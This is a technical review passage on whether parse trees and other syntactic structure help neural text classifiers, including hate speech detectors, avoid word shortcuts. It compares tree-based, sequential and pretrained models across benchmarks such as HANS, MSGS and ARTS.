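Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) ran the control on a tree LSTM in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*. This network starts with one vector per word and merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, using learned weights to set how much of each goes into the result. The tree fixes the order of the merges, and the last merge produces a vector for the whole sentence. Every binary tree over n words has n − 1 merges, so changing the tree doesn't change the number of weights or merges, but it does change how many merges lie between each word and the final vector.

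They compared five kinds of tree:

| Tree | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parsed | A parser groups the words into phrases | [[my neighbours] [deserve [some respect]]] |
| Balanced | Split the sentence in half, then split each half | [[[my neighbours] deserve] [some respect]] |
| Left-branching | Merge from left to right | [[[[my neighbours] deserve] some] respect] |
| Right-branching | Merge from right to left | [my [neighbours [deserve [some respect]]]] |
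| Learned | The network learns from the task which neighbours to merge | Varies |

The balanced, left-branching and right-branching trees are trivial. In the example, the balanced tree even separates the verb from its object.

The table below gives the results on all ten tasks, each averaged over five training runs. In these versions, a BiLSTM first processes the sentence and supplies the word vectors. The first seven rows give accuracy in percent, and the last three give BLEU, which measures how closely a generated text matches a reference text.

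| Task | Parsed | Balanced | Left | Right | Learned | BiLSTM, no tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG News) | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Amazon reviews, star rating | 49.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| Type of Wikipedia article | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Semantic relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
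| Inference between sentences | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Missing conjunction | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
| Paraphrase | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 20.2 |
| English–Chinese translation | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the input sentence | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 75.3 | 67.0 |

At least one trivial tree beat the parsed tree on seven tasks and tied with it on two. The parsed tree led only in classifying reviews as positive or negative, by 0.1 points.

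Most of the differences in classification are too small to rank the trees. The balanced tree leads by one point on the semantic relation test, but the test has only about 2,700 sentences, so a score near 69% has a sampling error of about 0.9 points. The news scores of 92.0 and 92.1 are practically identical. Parsing brought no visible advantage in these results, though they don't establish that balanced trees are better than parsed ones.

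The parsed tree beat the balanced tree on seven of the ten tasks when the network started from fixed word vectors, without the BiLSTM, but on only two with it. None of the seven gains exceeded 0.4 points. The parse may add little once a BiLSTM has processed the sentence in order. If so, a parse should help the basic DepGCN, which starts from fixed vectors, more than SyLSTM.

### Why a trivial tree can do well

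Shi and colleagues attribute the results to how close the crucial words are to the final vector. Sentences in the semantic relation data average 23 words. In a balanced tree over 23 words, every word is four or five merges from the final vector. In a left-branching tree, the first word is 22 merges away, and each merge can lose some of that word's information.

To test this explanation, they generated random trees of varying depth. At each step, the procedure split a group of words in half with probability ρ, and otherwise split off a single word. Setting ρ to 0 gives a left-branching tree, and setting it to 1 gives a balanced one. Scores on semantic relations, translation and sentence reproduction generally rose as ρ increased and the trees became shallower. None of these trees encoded grammar, so depth alone affected the scores.

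The right-branching tree performed best on all three generation tasks for a related reason. It puts the first words of the sentence nearest the final vector, and a network that generates text from left to right must produce those words first. Mistakes there make later words harder to get right.

Pooling also shortens the path from each word to the final decision, and it doesn't need a tree. When Shi and colleagues added a layer that computes a learned weighted average of all the vectors, the BiLSTM scored 72.5% on semantic relations, the same as the balanced tree and slightly above the parsed tree's 72.2%. With max pooling, which DepGCN also uses, the BiLSTM scored 71.8%, and the parsed tree had the lowest score of the five encoders compared, 69.7%.

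This applies only partly to hate speech detectors, because the study used only constituency trees, whereas DepGCN and SyLSTM use dependency parses and combine words differently. Shi and colleagues also say they do not consider parse trees useless.

### Distant words and learned trees

*When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?* (Li, Luong and colleagues, 2015) found a clearer role for trees when it compared networks that follow a parse with networks that read words in order. On semantic relations, the tree LSTM reached 76.7% and the bidirectional LSTM 75.2%. Simpler networks without LSTM gates reached 74.8% with trees and 73.0% without. Li and colleagues concluded that trees help mainly when a task depends on connecting two important words that are far apart, because the tree brings them together early.

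This gives some support to Narang and Brew's view of abuse as a relation between a speaker and a target, because semantic relation extraction is the closest of these tasks to what they describe. But trees gave little or no benefit on the other tasks. The bidirectional LSTM scored slightly higher than the tree LSTM on question answering, relations between clauses and one of two sentiment datasets.

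On the other sentiment dataset, Li and colleagues replaced the parse with a simpler method. They cut sentences at commas and other punctuation, processed each piece separately and combined the results. Over 20 runs, this reached 50.7% on five grades of sentiment, compared with 50.4% for the tree LSTM and 49.8% for an ordinary bidirectional LSTM. Much of the benefit of a tree may therefore come from breaking long sentences into shorter pieces.

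The semantic relation results are consistent with those of Shi and colleagues, whose parsed tree also beat the BiLSTM, by 1.2 points. But their balanced tree beat it by 2.2 points, so a gain over a sequential model does not by itself show that grammar helped. Li and colleagues first used the parse to select the path between the two nouns, while Shi and colleagues gave the network the whole sentence. A balanced tree cannot select the relevant words in this way, so the later study does not show how much this use of syntax helps.

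Networks that learn their own trees provide another test, because they should discover something like grammar if good trees have to be grammatical. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, trained two of these networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The better one reached 69.5%, compared with 68.1% for a network that merged words in the same way but had learned to parse.

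The better network's trees did not resemble any grammar the researchers knew. They scored 23.7 out of 100 for agreement with a standard parser's trees, while random trees scored 27.0. Trees from separate training runs agreed only moderately, at 49.9. The network often merged the first two words of a sentence whatever they were, producing phrases such as "we briefly". Its trees were also shallower than the parser's, with an average depth of 4.1 against 5.7, which fits the explanation by distance. The other network almost always merged from left to right.

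Williams and colleagues also supplied fixed trees to a single encoder:

| Trees supplied | With a recurrent network reading first | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Balanced | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Random | 68.0% | 66.2% |

The pattern matches the one in the ten-task study. Grammar seems to help a little when the classifier receives words without context, and the advantage nearly disappears when another network has already processed the sentence in order. Each figure is the best of five runs, so a lead of about one point is only suggestive.

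### A dependency graph with the links replaced

The experiments so far are old by the field's standards, and they used phrase structure or networks unlike DepGCN. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Does syntax matter?*, came closer to the design of the hate speech models. They studied aspect sentiment, the task of judging the opinion about one named thing. In "great food but the service was dreadful", the opinion is positive about the food and negative about the service. As in hate speech detection, the classifier has to work out what a hostile word applies to.

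One of their three models was a GCN on top of a BiLSTM, much like SyLSTM. They kept the model and changed the tree. The trivial version was a chain that linked each word to its neighbours. They also derived trees from RoBERTa by hiding pairs of words and measuring how much hiding one word changed the vector for the other. A large change counted as a strong link. The table shows accuracy on two sets of reviews and one set of tweets, averaged over three runs:

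| Model | Restaurants | Laptops | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM without a graph | 77.6 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| GCN with a chain | 80.9 | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| GCN with the parser's tree | 81.4 | 75.5 | 72.4 |
| GCN with a tree from RoBERTa | 81.2 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| GCN with a tree from RoBERTa, trained on the task first | 82.3 | 76.3 | 73.8 |

The GCN achieved most of its improvement over the BiLSTM without syntax. On restaurant reviews, it gained 3.8 points with the parser's tree and 3.3 with a chain. On tweets, the gains were 1.0 and 0.6. A study that left out the chain result would have credited syntax with the whole improvement.

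Still, syntax probably contributed something. The parser's tree beat the chain in all three models on all three English datasets, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Each test set is small, with 692 tweets in the Twitter set, so many of the individual differences could be chance, but chance is less likely to explain why the tree did better in all nine comparisons.

The best tree came from the version of RoBERTa already trained on the task and, as before, it put the important words close together. In the Twitter data, sentiment words were on average 3.6 links from the thing under discussion in that tree, compared with 4.3 in the parser's tree and 7.9 in the chain. This is a concern for identity-term bias because, if skewed training data make "gay" predictive of abuse, a tree adapted to the task may also bring that word closer to the decision.

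The graph lost its advantage when Dai and colleagues put it on top of RoBERTa itself. RoBERTa with a simple classifier reached 87.4% on restaurants, 83.8% on laptops and 77.2% on tweets. Adding the GCN with the parser's tree lowered these scores to 86.9%, 81.7% and 75.3%. The other two models gained at most 0.4 points on the reviews and also did worse on tweets. The extra layers may have been hard to train alongside RoBERTa, but this result is what we would expect from the earlier redundancy argument.

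### When a correct parse helps a transformer

Sachan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Do Syntax Trees Help Pre-trained Transformers Extract Information?*, found a case where grammar did cause a large gain. They added a graph network to BERT in two ways, either on top of its output ("late fusion") or by feeding the graph's vectors into its attention layers ("joint fusion"). They then varied the quality of the parses. The main task was to find who did what to whom in newspaper sentences:

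| Source of the parse | Governing words correct | Late fusion, F1 | Joint fusion, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General parser | 84.2% | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Parser trained on the same kind of text | 92.7% | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Human annotators | taken as correct | 90.1 | 91.0 |

BERT without a parse scored 87.5, so human parses added up to 3.5 points, while automatic ones added almost nothing. The architecture was the same with both kinds of parse, so extra weights and shorter paths can't explain the difference between them. Correct syntax can contain information that BERT lacks or fails to use.

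The task favours syntax, though, because the answers are phrases of the sentence and a correct tree reveals part of the solution. Human parses did not help BERT find names of people and organisations, or make it more robust on new kinds of text. When Sachan and colleagues moved from newspaper articles to a mixed collection of genres, BERT lost 6.9% of its score with or without the parse.

Hate speech filters need automatic parsers because linguists can't parse every post by hand. If a parser that is right about 93% of the words in edited text brings no gain, one that makes more mistakes on tweets is unlikely to do better on the same task. A result from aspect sentiment is slightly more hopeful. The model in *BiSyn-GAT+* (2022), which uses BERT and both kinds of parse, scored higher with the more accurate of two automatic parsers.

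A transformer that is first trained to parse doesn't need parsed input when it is used, but this training made little difference in English. Glavaš and Vulić also tried it across languages. They trained multilingual models to parse German, French, Turkish or Chinese, then trained them on a task in English and tested them on that task in the language they had learned to parse. The gains were small and inconsistent.

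The parsing data also gave the model more text in the target language, which could explain those gains. Glavaš and Vulić therefore compared parsing with additional training on plain text. This control works like a trivial tree, keeping the exposure to the language but removing the grammatical labels. They found comparable gains from both.

### A test where trivial trees fail

The strongest recent reply is *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (Zhao, Xve and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary language model predicts the next word. A syntactic language model also predicts brackets that mark phrases, as in "(Write (an essay) quickly)". The brackets make the text longer and give the model more computation to work with, so Zhao and colleagues asked, as the earlier studies had, whether syntax itself produces the gains. They tested this by replacing the real trees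 with trivial ones.

They trained all their models from scratch on newspaper text, using a small GPT-2 transformer and automatic parses. They then measured syntactic generalisation with tests of six grammatical phenomena. For example, a test might check whether "are" has lower surprisal than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". A word's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it.

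| Trees in the training text | Syntactic generalisation (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Parsed | 73.1 | 20.0 |
| Parsed, made binary | 78.1 | 22.7 |
| Left-branching | 54.2 | 21.9 |
| Right-branching | 42.5 | 21.2 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the figures for the models with trees are upper bounds. On grammar, the standard parsed version beat the trivial trees by 19 and 31 points. The binary parsed version, which is a fairer comparison because the trivial trees are also binary, beat them by 24 and 36. Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large. When Zhao and colleagues trained another of their syntactic models three times, its score had a standard deviation of only 0.3.

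Models with trivial trees did worse than models with no trees, so extra computation can't account for the gain. Training to predict meaningless brackets seems to have harmed the models' grammar. But real parses didn't always help. A version that used non-binary trees and marked only the ends of phrases scored 36.0, lower than either trivial tree. It had to infer separately where each phrase began, and it seems to have learned this badly.

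With parsed trees, average scores also rose on two practical tasks, from 18.8 to 20.9 for summaries and from 10.4 to 11.0 for dialogue. But Zhao and colleagues did not test trivial trees on either task, and the syntactic models received a parse of the input that the ordinary model did not. The gains could therefore come from syntax, the longer input or both.

### How both results can hold

These findings are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues because the experiments use the tree differently. A tree LSTM is given the tree and uses it only to set the order in which it combines words. A balanced tree works well for this because it keeps every word close to the final representation. A syntactic language model must also predict the tree, so it has to learn where phrases begin and end when trained on real trees, whereas with trivial trees it learns a bracketing rule that doesn't help with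 grammar.

The measures differ too. A reader can often tell the topic of a news story from a few words in any order, so a network can score well on topic classification without using grammar. A test of verb agreement, by contrast, is designed so that individual words are not enough to find the right answer.

Suppose that grammar decides the label of 20 posts in a test set of 1,000. A classifier with real parses gets all 20 right, the same classifier with trivial trees gets 10 right, and they do equally well on the other 980. Their accuracies on the full set differ by one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for chance. On those 20 posts alone, their accuracies are 100% and 50%.

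Standard hate speech datasets are probably closer to the large test set. On the Davidson data, BERT lost only one point of accuracy when Mastromattei and colleagues shuffled the words. If classifiers using real and trivial trees were equally accurate on such data, that would show that syntax did not produce the gain in accuracy, but the two classifiers could still treat "I am a gay man" differently.

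## Whether structure resists word shortcuts in controlled tests

A test can reveal such a difference only if a rule based on individual words and a rule based on the relations between words give different labels to many of its sentences. Hate speech datasets contain few such sentences, but researchers working on other tasks have designed tests that focus on them.

These tests share a design. The training data fit two rules about equally well, a surface rule about which words occur or where they stand, and a structural rule about how they relate. The test items are ones on which the two rules give different answers, so a model's answers show which rule it learned. For an identity term, the design could look like this:

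| Use | Sentence | Rule: contains "gay" | Rule: a group is the object of "despise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | I despise gay men | toxic | toxic |
| Training | I despise traffic | harmless | harmless |
| Test | Gay men despise traffic | toxic | harmless |

The training sentences fit both rules equally well, so the model's answer to the last sentence depends on its architecture, its random starting weights or its earlier training. Researchers call this kind of preference for one rule over another an inductive bias. If a parse protects against word shortcuts, it should bias the model towards the structural rule. No published study of a syntactic hate speech detector seems to use this kind of test, so the evidence comes from four tests built for other purposes.

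### HANS: does one sentence follow from another?

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learn three crude rules from MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Each rule answers "entailed" under a different condition:

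| Heuristic | Answer "entailed" if the hypothesis is | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | a complete branch of the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 |

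The rules are nested, so each count includes the counts below it. The lexical overlap rule is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs it covers, compared with 80% (40 of 50 posts) for the identity-term rule in the invented data. About half of the exceptions (133 of 261) have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, based on the word "not".

The test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. McCoy and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model (DA), a sequential network (ESIM), a network that combines words along a parse tree (SPINN) and BERT. In the last three columns, the first figure is accuracy in percent where the heuristic is right, and the second is accuracy where it is wrong:

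| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 97 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 1 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 2 | 96 / 6 | 93 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |

Guessing would give 50%, and three linguists who labelled a sample of the pairs averaged 97%. All four models almost always answered "entailed".

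SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on pairs where the subsequence and constituent heuristics fail. McCoy and colleagues concluded that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's tree structure helped it use that evidence. However, part of the advantage comes from SPINN answering "not entailed" more often overall. On the constituent pairs, it gave that answer for 11% of the pairs where it was correct and 7% of those where it was incorrect. This difference was four points, compared with 14 for BERT, which had no parse. On the lexical overlap pairs, SPINN answered "not entailed" slightly more often when the hypothesis did follow than when it didn't.

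SPINN also succeeded mainly on a few sentence types. It was right for 29% of clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless" and 20% of clauses joined by "or", but for at most 2% of the other constituent pairs. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, so that "The senators mentioned the artist" became "The artist mentioned the senators", it was right 3% of the time. Bad parses are unlikely to explain these results, since McCoy and colleagues found the parser's output generally correct.

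The constituent heuristic is a structural shortcut. It labels a hypothesis "entailed" whenever the hypothesis forms a complete branch of the premise's parse tree, even when a word such as "if" cancels the inference. A bag-of-words model cannot represent this rule, but a tree-based network should learn it easily because it computes a vector for each branch. A parse can therefore make a new shortcut available without removing the word-based one. The scores don't show that SPINN learned the structural one, because a model that relies on lexical overlap makes the same mistakes.

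BERT's performance on HANS has hardly improved since 2019. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinary BERT scores 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A training method that counteracts known shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, although that score varied widely between runs.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) tested a richer kind of structure, the Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which is a graph of a sentence's meaning that abstracts away from its wording. An AMR should be more useful here than a parse because it represents who did what to whom in the same way for active and passive sentences. BERT scored 52% on HANS without the AMR, 47% with it written out as text and 49% with it encoded by a graph network. Adding the AMR mostly replaced one bias with another. BERT alone answered "entailed" for about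 95% of the pairs, while both versions with the AMR strongly favoured "not entailed".

GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model, reached 82% without training on MNLI, and 87% when Min and colleagues added the graph to its prompt. But the graph lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%. Min and colleagues attribute both changes to the graph exaggerating small differences between sentences and so pushing GPT-4o towards "not entailed". The difference in accuracy between BERT and GPT-4o is far larger than any gain from added structure in these experiments.

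### Question formation: when the tree is right, wrong or missing

The models compared on HANS differ in many ways besides the parse. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) isolated the effect of tree structure in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog does bark" into "Does the dog bark?". In every training question, the main verb's auxiliary ("does") was also the first auxiliary in the sentence. A network could therefore learn either a structural rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) or a positional rule (move the first auxiliary).

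Moving the main auxiliary in "The dog that doesn't bite does bark" gives the question "Does the dog that doesn't bite bark?", while moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the dog that bite does bark?". The first word of the output therefore shows which rule a network follows.

A second task was to change past-tense verbs to the present. In "The dog by the trees slept", the verb should agree with its subject ("sleeps"), but a network that had learned to use the nearest noun would write "sleep". McCoy and colleagues trained each network from 100 random starting points. The table gives the median share of test sentences on which it followed the structural rule:

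| Network | Parse it received | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | None | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential | Correct, as brackets in the text | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-based | Trivial, always right-branching | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-based | Correct | 99% | 94% |

The two tree-based networks have the same architecture, so the difference of about 90 points between them is clearly due to the correct parse. The sequential network that received the correct parse as brackets in the text improved markedly on questions, but it still followed the structural rule less than half the time and did not improve on tense. Only the network that combined words in the order set by the correct parse usually followed the structural rule on both tasks.

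Networks designed to learn structure on their own did not reliably learn it. The ON-LSTM, whose memory is organised to encourage tree-like processing, scored 5% on both tasks. Some sequential networks followed the structural rule on questions, in one case 78% of the time, but none did so on tense. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute the successes on questions to features of that task and not to a general preference for structure. One type of network scored from 17% to 90% on questions depending on its random starting weights, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of hate speech detectors based on a single training run.

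Using a parse tree did not always make the network follow the structural rule. The successful network used the tree both to read the input and to build the output. When it used the tree only to read the input and wrote its output word by word, it followed the structural rule on 13% of the questions. The tree-based network also learned the rule about position instead when the training examples clearly supported it, perfectly for questions and with 99% accuracy for tense.

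Researchers have since found ways for networks to learn the structural rule without a correct parse. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, list methods found since 2020, including pretraining on large amounts of text and continuing to train long after a network's scores have stopped improving. Their own method gives the network a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved. Parsing programs use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. They trained their networks on plain sentences, without parses, and the best type was a transformer whose stack can keep several possible analyses open at once. In one case, a network with a stack produced the entire question correctly 32% of the time, while earlier networks without parses typically scored zero. The tree-based network of 2020 reached 69% on that stricter measure,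 so correct trees still have an advantage.

### MSGS: how pretraining changes the preference

Pretraining matters most for current classifiers, and *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures how much of it a model needs. Its test, MSGS, pairs four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 classification tasks. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". "Cats who eat mice are purring" has the linguistic feature, while "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. Every training sentence has both features or neither, and every test sentence has exactly one.

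The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic rule's labels. It is 1 if the model always follows that rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If the classes are equally large and the model follows the linguistic rule on 80% of the examples in each, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, and also tested the published version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. In control tasks, where only one feature predicted the label, most of the models could recognise most of the features. In the ambiguous tasks, however, the twelve versions trained on less data mostly followed the surface rule. Only the published RoBERTa fairly regularly favoured linguistic features, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

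These results support the earlier point that a model can represent grammar without using it. They also suggest roughly how much more text a model needs before it starts to prefer grammar. On the tasks involving the word "the", the published RoBERTa usually ignored the word and followed the linguistic rule. None of the other versions did this without help.

That help consisted of a few training sentences on which the rules disagree. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with such sentences:

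| Words of pretraining text | Share of disagreeing sentences at which most runs switch to the linguistic rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | not reached at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already switching at 0% |

Ten sentences out of 10,000 were enough for the published RoBERTa when the two features were an irregular past-tense verb and capitalised words. Among surface features, the models relied heavily on capitalisation, less on particular words and word order, and rarely on sentence length.

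Later results fit this pattern, with exceptions. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports largely negative MSGS scores, which means that most entries relied more on surface features than on linguistic ones. ELC-BERT, a version of BERT with a modified architecture, had high positive scores on average and sometimes beat Llama 2, which was trained on far more text. Architecture can therefore make up for some of the missing data.

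### ARTS: whose opinion word is it?

The fourth test is the closest to hate speech in subject matter. It uses aspect sentiment, the task that Dai and colleagues studied, in which a model judges the opinion about a single target. Ordinary test sets measure this skill poorly. In *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) found that in about 80% of the test items in two standard sets of reviews, everything mentioned receives the same judgement, so a model can get these items right without working out which opinion belongs to which target.

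They made three kinds of changes to the reviews to create a new test set, ARTS. Take "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", with the burgers as the target:

- Reversing the target's opinion gives "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", and the answer should change.
- Reversing the other opinions gives "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries", and the answer should stay the same.
- Adding opposite opinions about other things, such as terrible service, should not change the answer either.

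The models saw only the original training reviews. Xing and colleagues count an item as correct only if the model gets the original and all its variants right. This is a strict measure. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each of four versions right would score 0.8⁴, or 41%. These are the results for restaurants, in percent:

| Model | Original reviews | All versions right | Target reversed | Others reversed | Opinions added |
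|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 76.0 | 14.6 | 29.0 | 61.3 | 52.3 |
| TD-LSTM | 78.1 | 30.2 | 35.0 | 75.7 | 70.2 |
| GCN over the dependency parse | 77.9 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 79.5 | 65.0 |
| BERT, not told the target | 80.6 | 10.9 | 44.8 | 57.2 | 30.9 |
| BERT | 83.0 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 83.3 | 79.2 |

The BERT model that was not given the target did better than the GCN on the original reviews, even though its input did not specify which opinion the question was about. The ordinary test hid this weakness almost completely.

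The GCN was more robust to distraction than the LSTM with attention, but TD-LSTM, which uses no parse, did better still on the strict measure. TD-LSTM reads the sentence from both ends towards the target, so it reads the words nearest the target last. On laptop reviews, adding irrelevant opinions lowered the GCN's score by 19.9 points and TD-LSTM's by only 7.4. Xing and colleagues attribute the robustness among the models without BERT to information about the target's position. In short reviews, a word's closeness to the target may indicate its relevance about as well as a parse link does.

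The GCN did better in a later comparison. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Aspect-specific Context Modeling for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, reran several models under the same settings and reported ordinary accuracy on ARTS. Among the four models without pretraining, the GCN led the next best by 1.3 points on the original restaurant reviews but by 6.7 points on ARTS. They did not include TD-LSTM, the sequential model that had beaten the GCN.

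With RoBERTa underneath, the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Laptops, ARTS | Restaurants, ARTS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, summary vector for the sentence | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| RoBERTa, average of the target's first and last word vectors | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| RoBERTa with a dependency GCN | 73.5 | 79.7 |
| RoBERTa with markers around the target | 75.9 | 80.9 |

Taking the vectors at the target's position added 18 to 19 points. The GCN, which also focuses on the target, did no better. Ma and colleagues got their best accuracy by placing a marker on either side of the target in the text, which requires no parser.

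Hou, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Ensemble Learning over Multiple Dependency Trees for Aspect-level Sentiment Classification*, found small gains from adding a graph network to BERT. The network kept the direction of the dependency links and combined the output of three parsers to reduce the effect of any one parser's mistakes. On Xing and colleagues' strict measure, it scored 57.5% on restaurants and 52.9% on laptops, compared with 54.8% and 50.9% for BERT. But its drop from the original reviews was nearly as large as BERT's on restaurants (27.7 points versus 28.2) and slightly larger on laptops (27.1 versus 26.7). The graph made the model somewhat more accurate overall, but not much more robust to the altered reviews. The BERT figures are identical to those of Xing and colleagues, so differences in training could explain part of a gain this small.

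*Dependency Reasoning for Aspect Sentiment Quadruple Prediction* (2026) tests five ways to write a dependency parse into the prompt of GPT-4o-mini. The choice of format and parser made relatively little difference. The model may process every format about equally well, or it may make little use of the parse. Testing prompts with trivial trees would help distinguish these explanations.

### How far the results apply to identity terms

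HANS results transfer least to detectors that read a single post, because the main shortcut HANS tests depends on the overlap between two sentences. Its subject and object swaps are still relevant, since a detector must also distinguish subject from object to tell who is attacking whom. SPINN scored 3% on these swaps, which shows that a network can receive a correct tree, including word order, and still fail to learn this distinction from skewed data.

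The question and tense tasks provide the best evidence that a correct parse can change which rule a network learns. But in these tasks the alternative to the structural rule is based on word position, and no single word predicts the answer. The successful network also used trees to produce its output, while a hate speech classifier produces only a label. The network learned the structural rule when the data fit both rules, but not when the data clearly supported the positional one. Harmless posts that annotators have marked as toxic for mentioning a group clearly support a word shortcut, so a parse is unlikely to stop a classifier from learning it.

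ARTS tests the right kind of relation, since the model must connect a hostile word to its target. However, it exposes a shortcut of reacting to any negative word in the sentence, which is closer to the errors Jin and colleagues found on harmless posts with a negative emotion than to false alarms caused by "gay". ARTS does not test whether the target's own name affects the answer. The models are also given the target, which accounted for most of RoBERTa's improvement. A hate speech detector could use the same approach, with or without a parser, by marking each identity term in a post and classifying separately whether the post attacks that group.

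The MSGS tasks with "the" come closest to the conflict between a word and a relation. They suggest that enough pretraining can lead a model to ignore a word that predicts the label perfectly, if a grammatical feature predicts it equally well. An identity term is a harder case because "the" is neutral, whereas a pretrained model has probably read many texts that use "gay" as an insult. Recognising an attack also takes more than grammar, and Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa still relies on surface rules in tasks that require knowledge of meaning and of the world. ToxDect-roberta, which had the largest shift in the comparison by Jin and colleagues, is built on a RoBERTa model.

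## Whether structure brings shortcuts of its own

A parse gives a classifier more features to learn from, and some of them may predict the label only because of how people collected or labelled the data. The classifier can then learn a structural shortcut, a rule that ties the label to the form of a sentence, such as a construction, a part-of-speech sequence, a length or a tree shape. The constituent heuristic in HANS is one such rule. Structural shortcuts fail on harmless text that has the same form.

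In the invented data from earlier, replacing an identity term with its grammatical role lowered the toxicity probability of a harmless sentence from 0.8 to 0.33. Other data would reverse the effect. Suppose that researchers find 300 hateful posts by searching for "Muslims" as the subject of a verb, and then add 700 harmless posts from another source. "Muslims" occurs in 100 of the harmless posts but is a subject in only ten of them. If the other words in "Muslims like tea" are neutral, naive Bayes gives these results:

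| Feature | Hateful posts with it | Harmless posts with it | Odds of hateful | Probability of hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Muslims" | 300 | 100 | 3 | 0.75 |
| "Muslims" as a subject | 300 | 10 | 30 | 0.97 |

The parse is correct, but it makes the false alarm worse. A grammatical relation is a safer cue than a word only if the sampling has skewed the relation less, and searching for examples by grammatical pattern skews the relation more than the word.

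### Tweets that share one construction

In 2022, Wiegand and colleagues built a dataset by searching for tweets in which the name of a group is the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything they attempt". The groups were gay people, Jews, Muslims and women, and the search terms included no slurs. Annotators judged 57% of the tweets hateful and 43% harmless.

Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, asked whether a classifier trained on these tweets can recognise hate in other constructions. For the comparison they took tweets from OLID that earlier annotators had marked as implicitly abusive, and labelled them for hate towards identity groups. These tweets vary more in grammar and in the groups they target. The table gives macro F1 for a support vector machine, a random forest (a vote among many decision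 trees, which have nothing to do with syntax) and naive Bayes:

| Test tweets | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 74.27 | 70.62 | 73.58 |
| Varied tweets | 53.21 | 51.30 | 58.63 |
| Varied tweets, groups that occur in the training data | 58.29 | 52.35 | 65.30 |
| Varied tweets, other groups | 52.28 | 50.76 | 57.35 |

The classes are about the same size, so guessing would score around 50. Two of the three classifiers did little better than that on the varied tweets.

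Unfamiliar target groups explain only part of the loss. In tests on familiar groups, the support vector machine recovered about 5 of the 21 points it had lost, the random forest 1 of 19, and naive Bayes 7 of 15.

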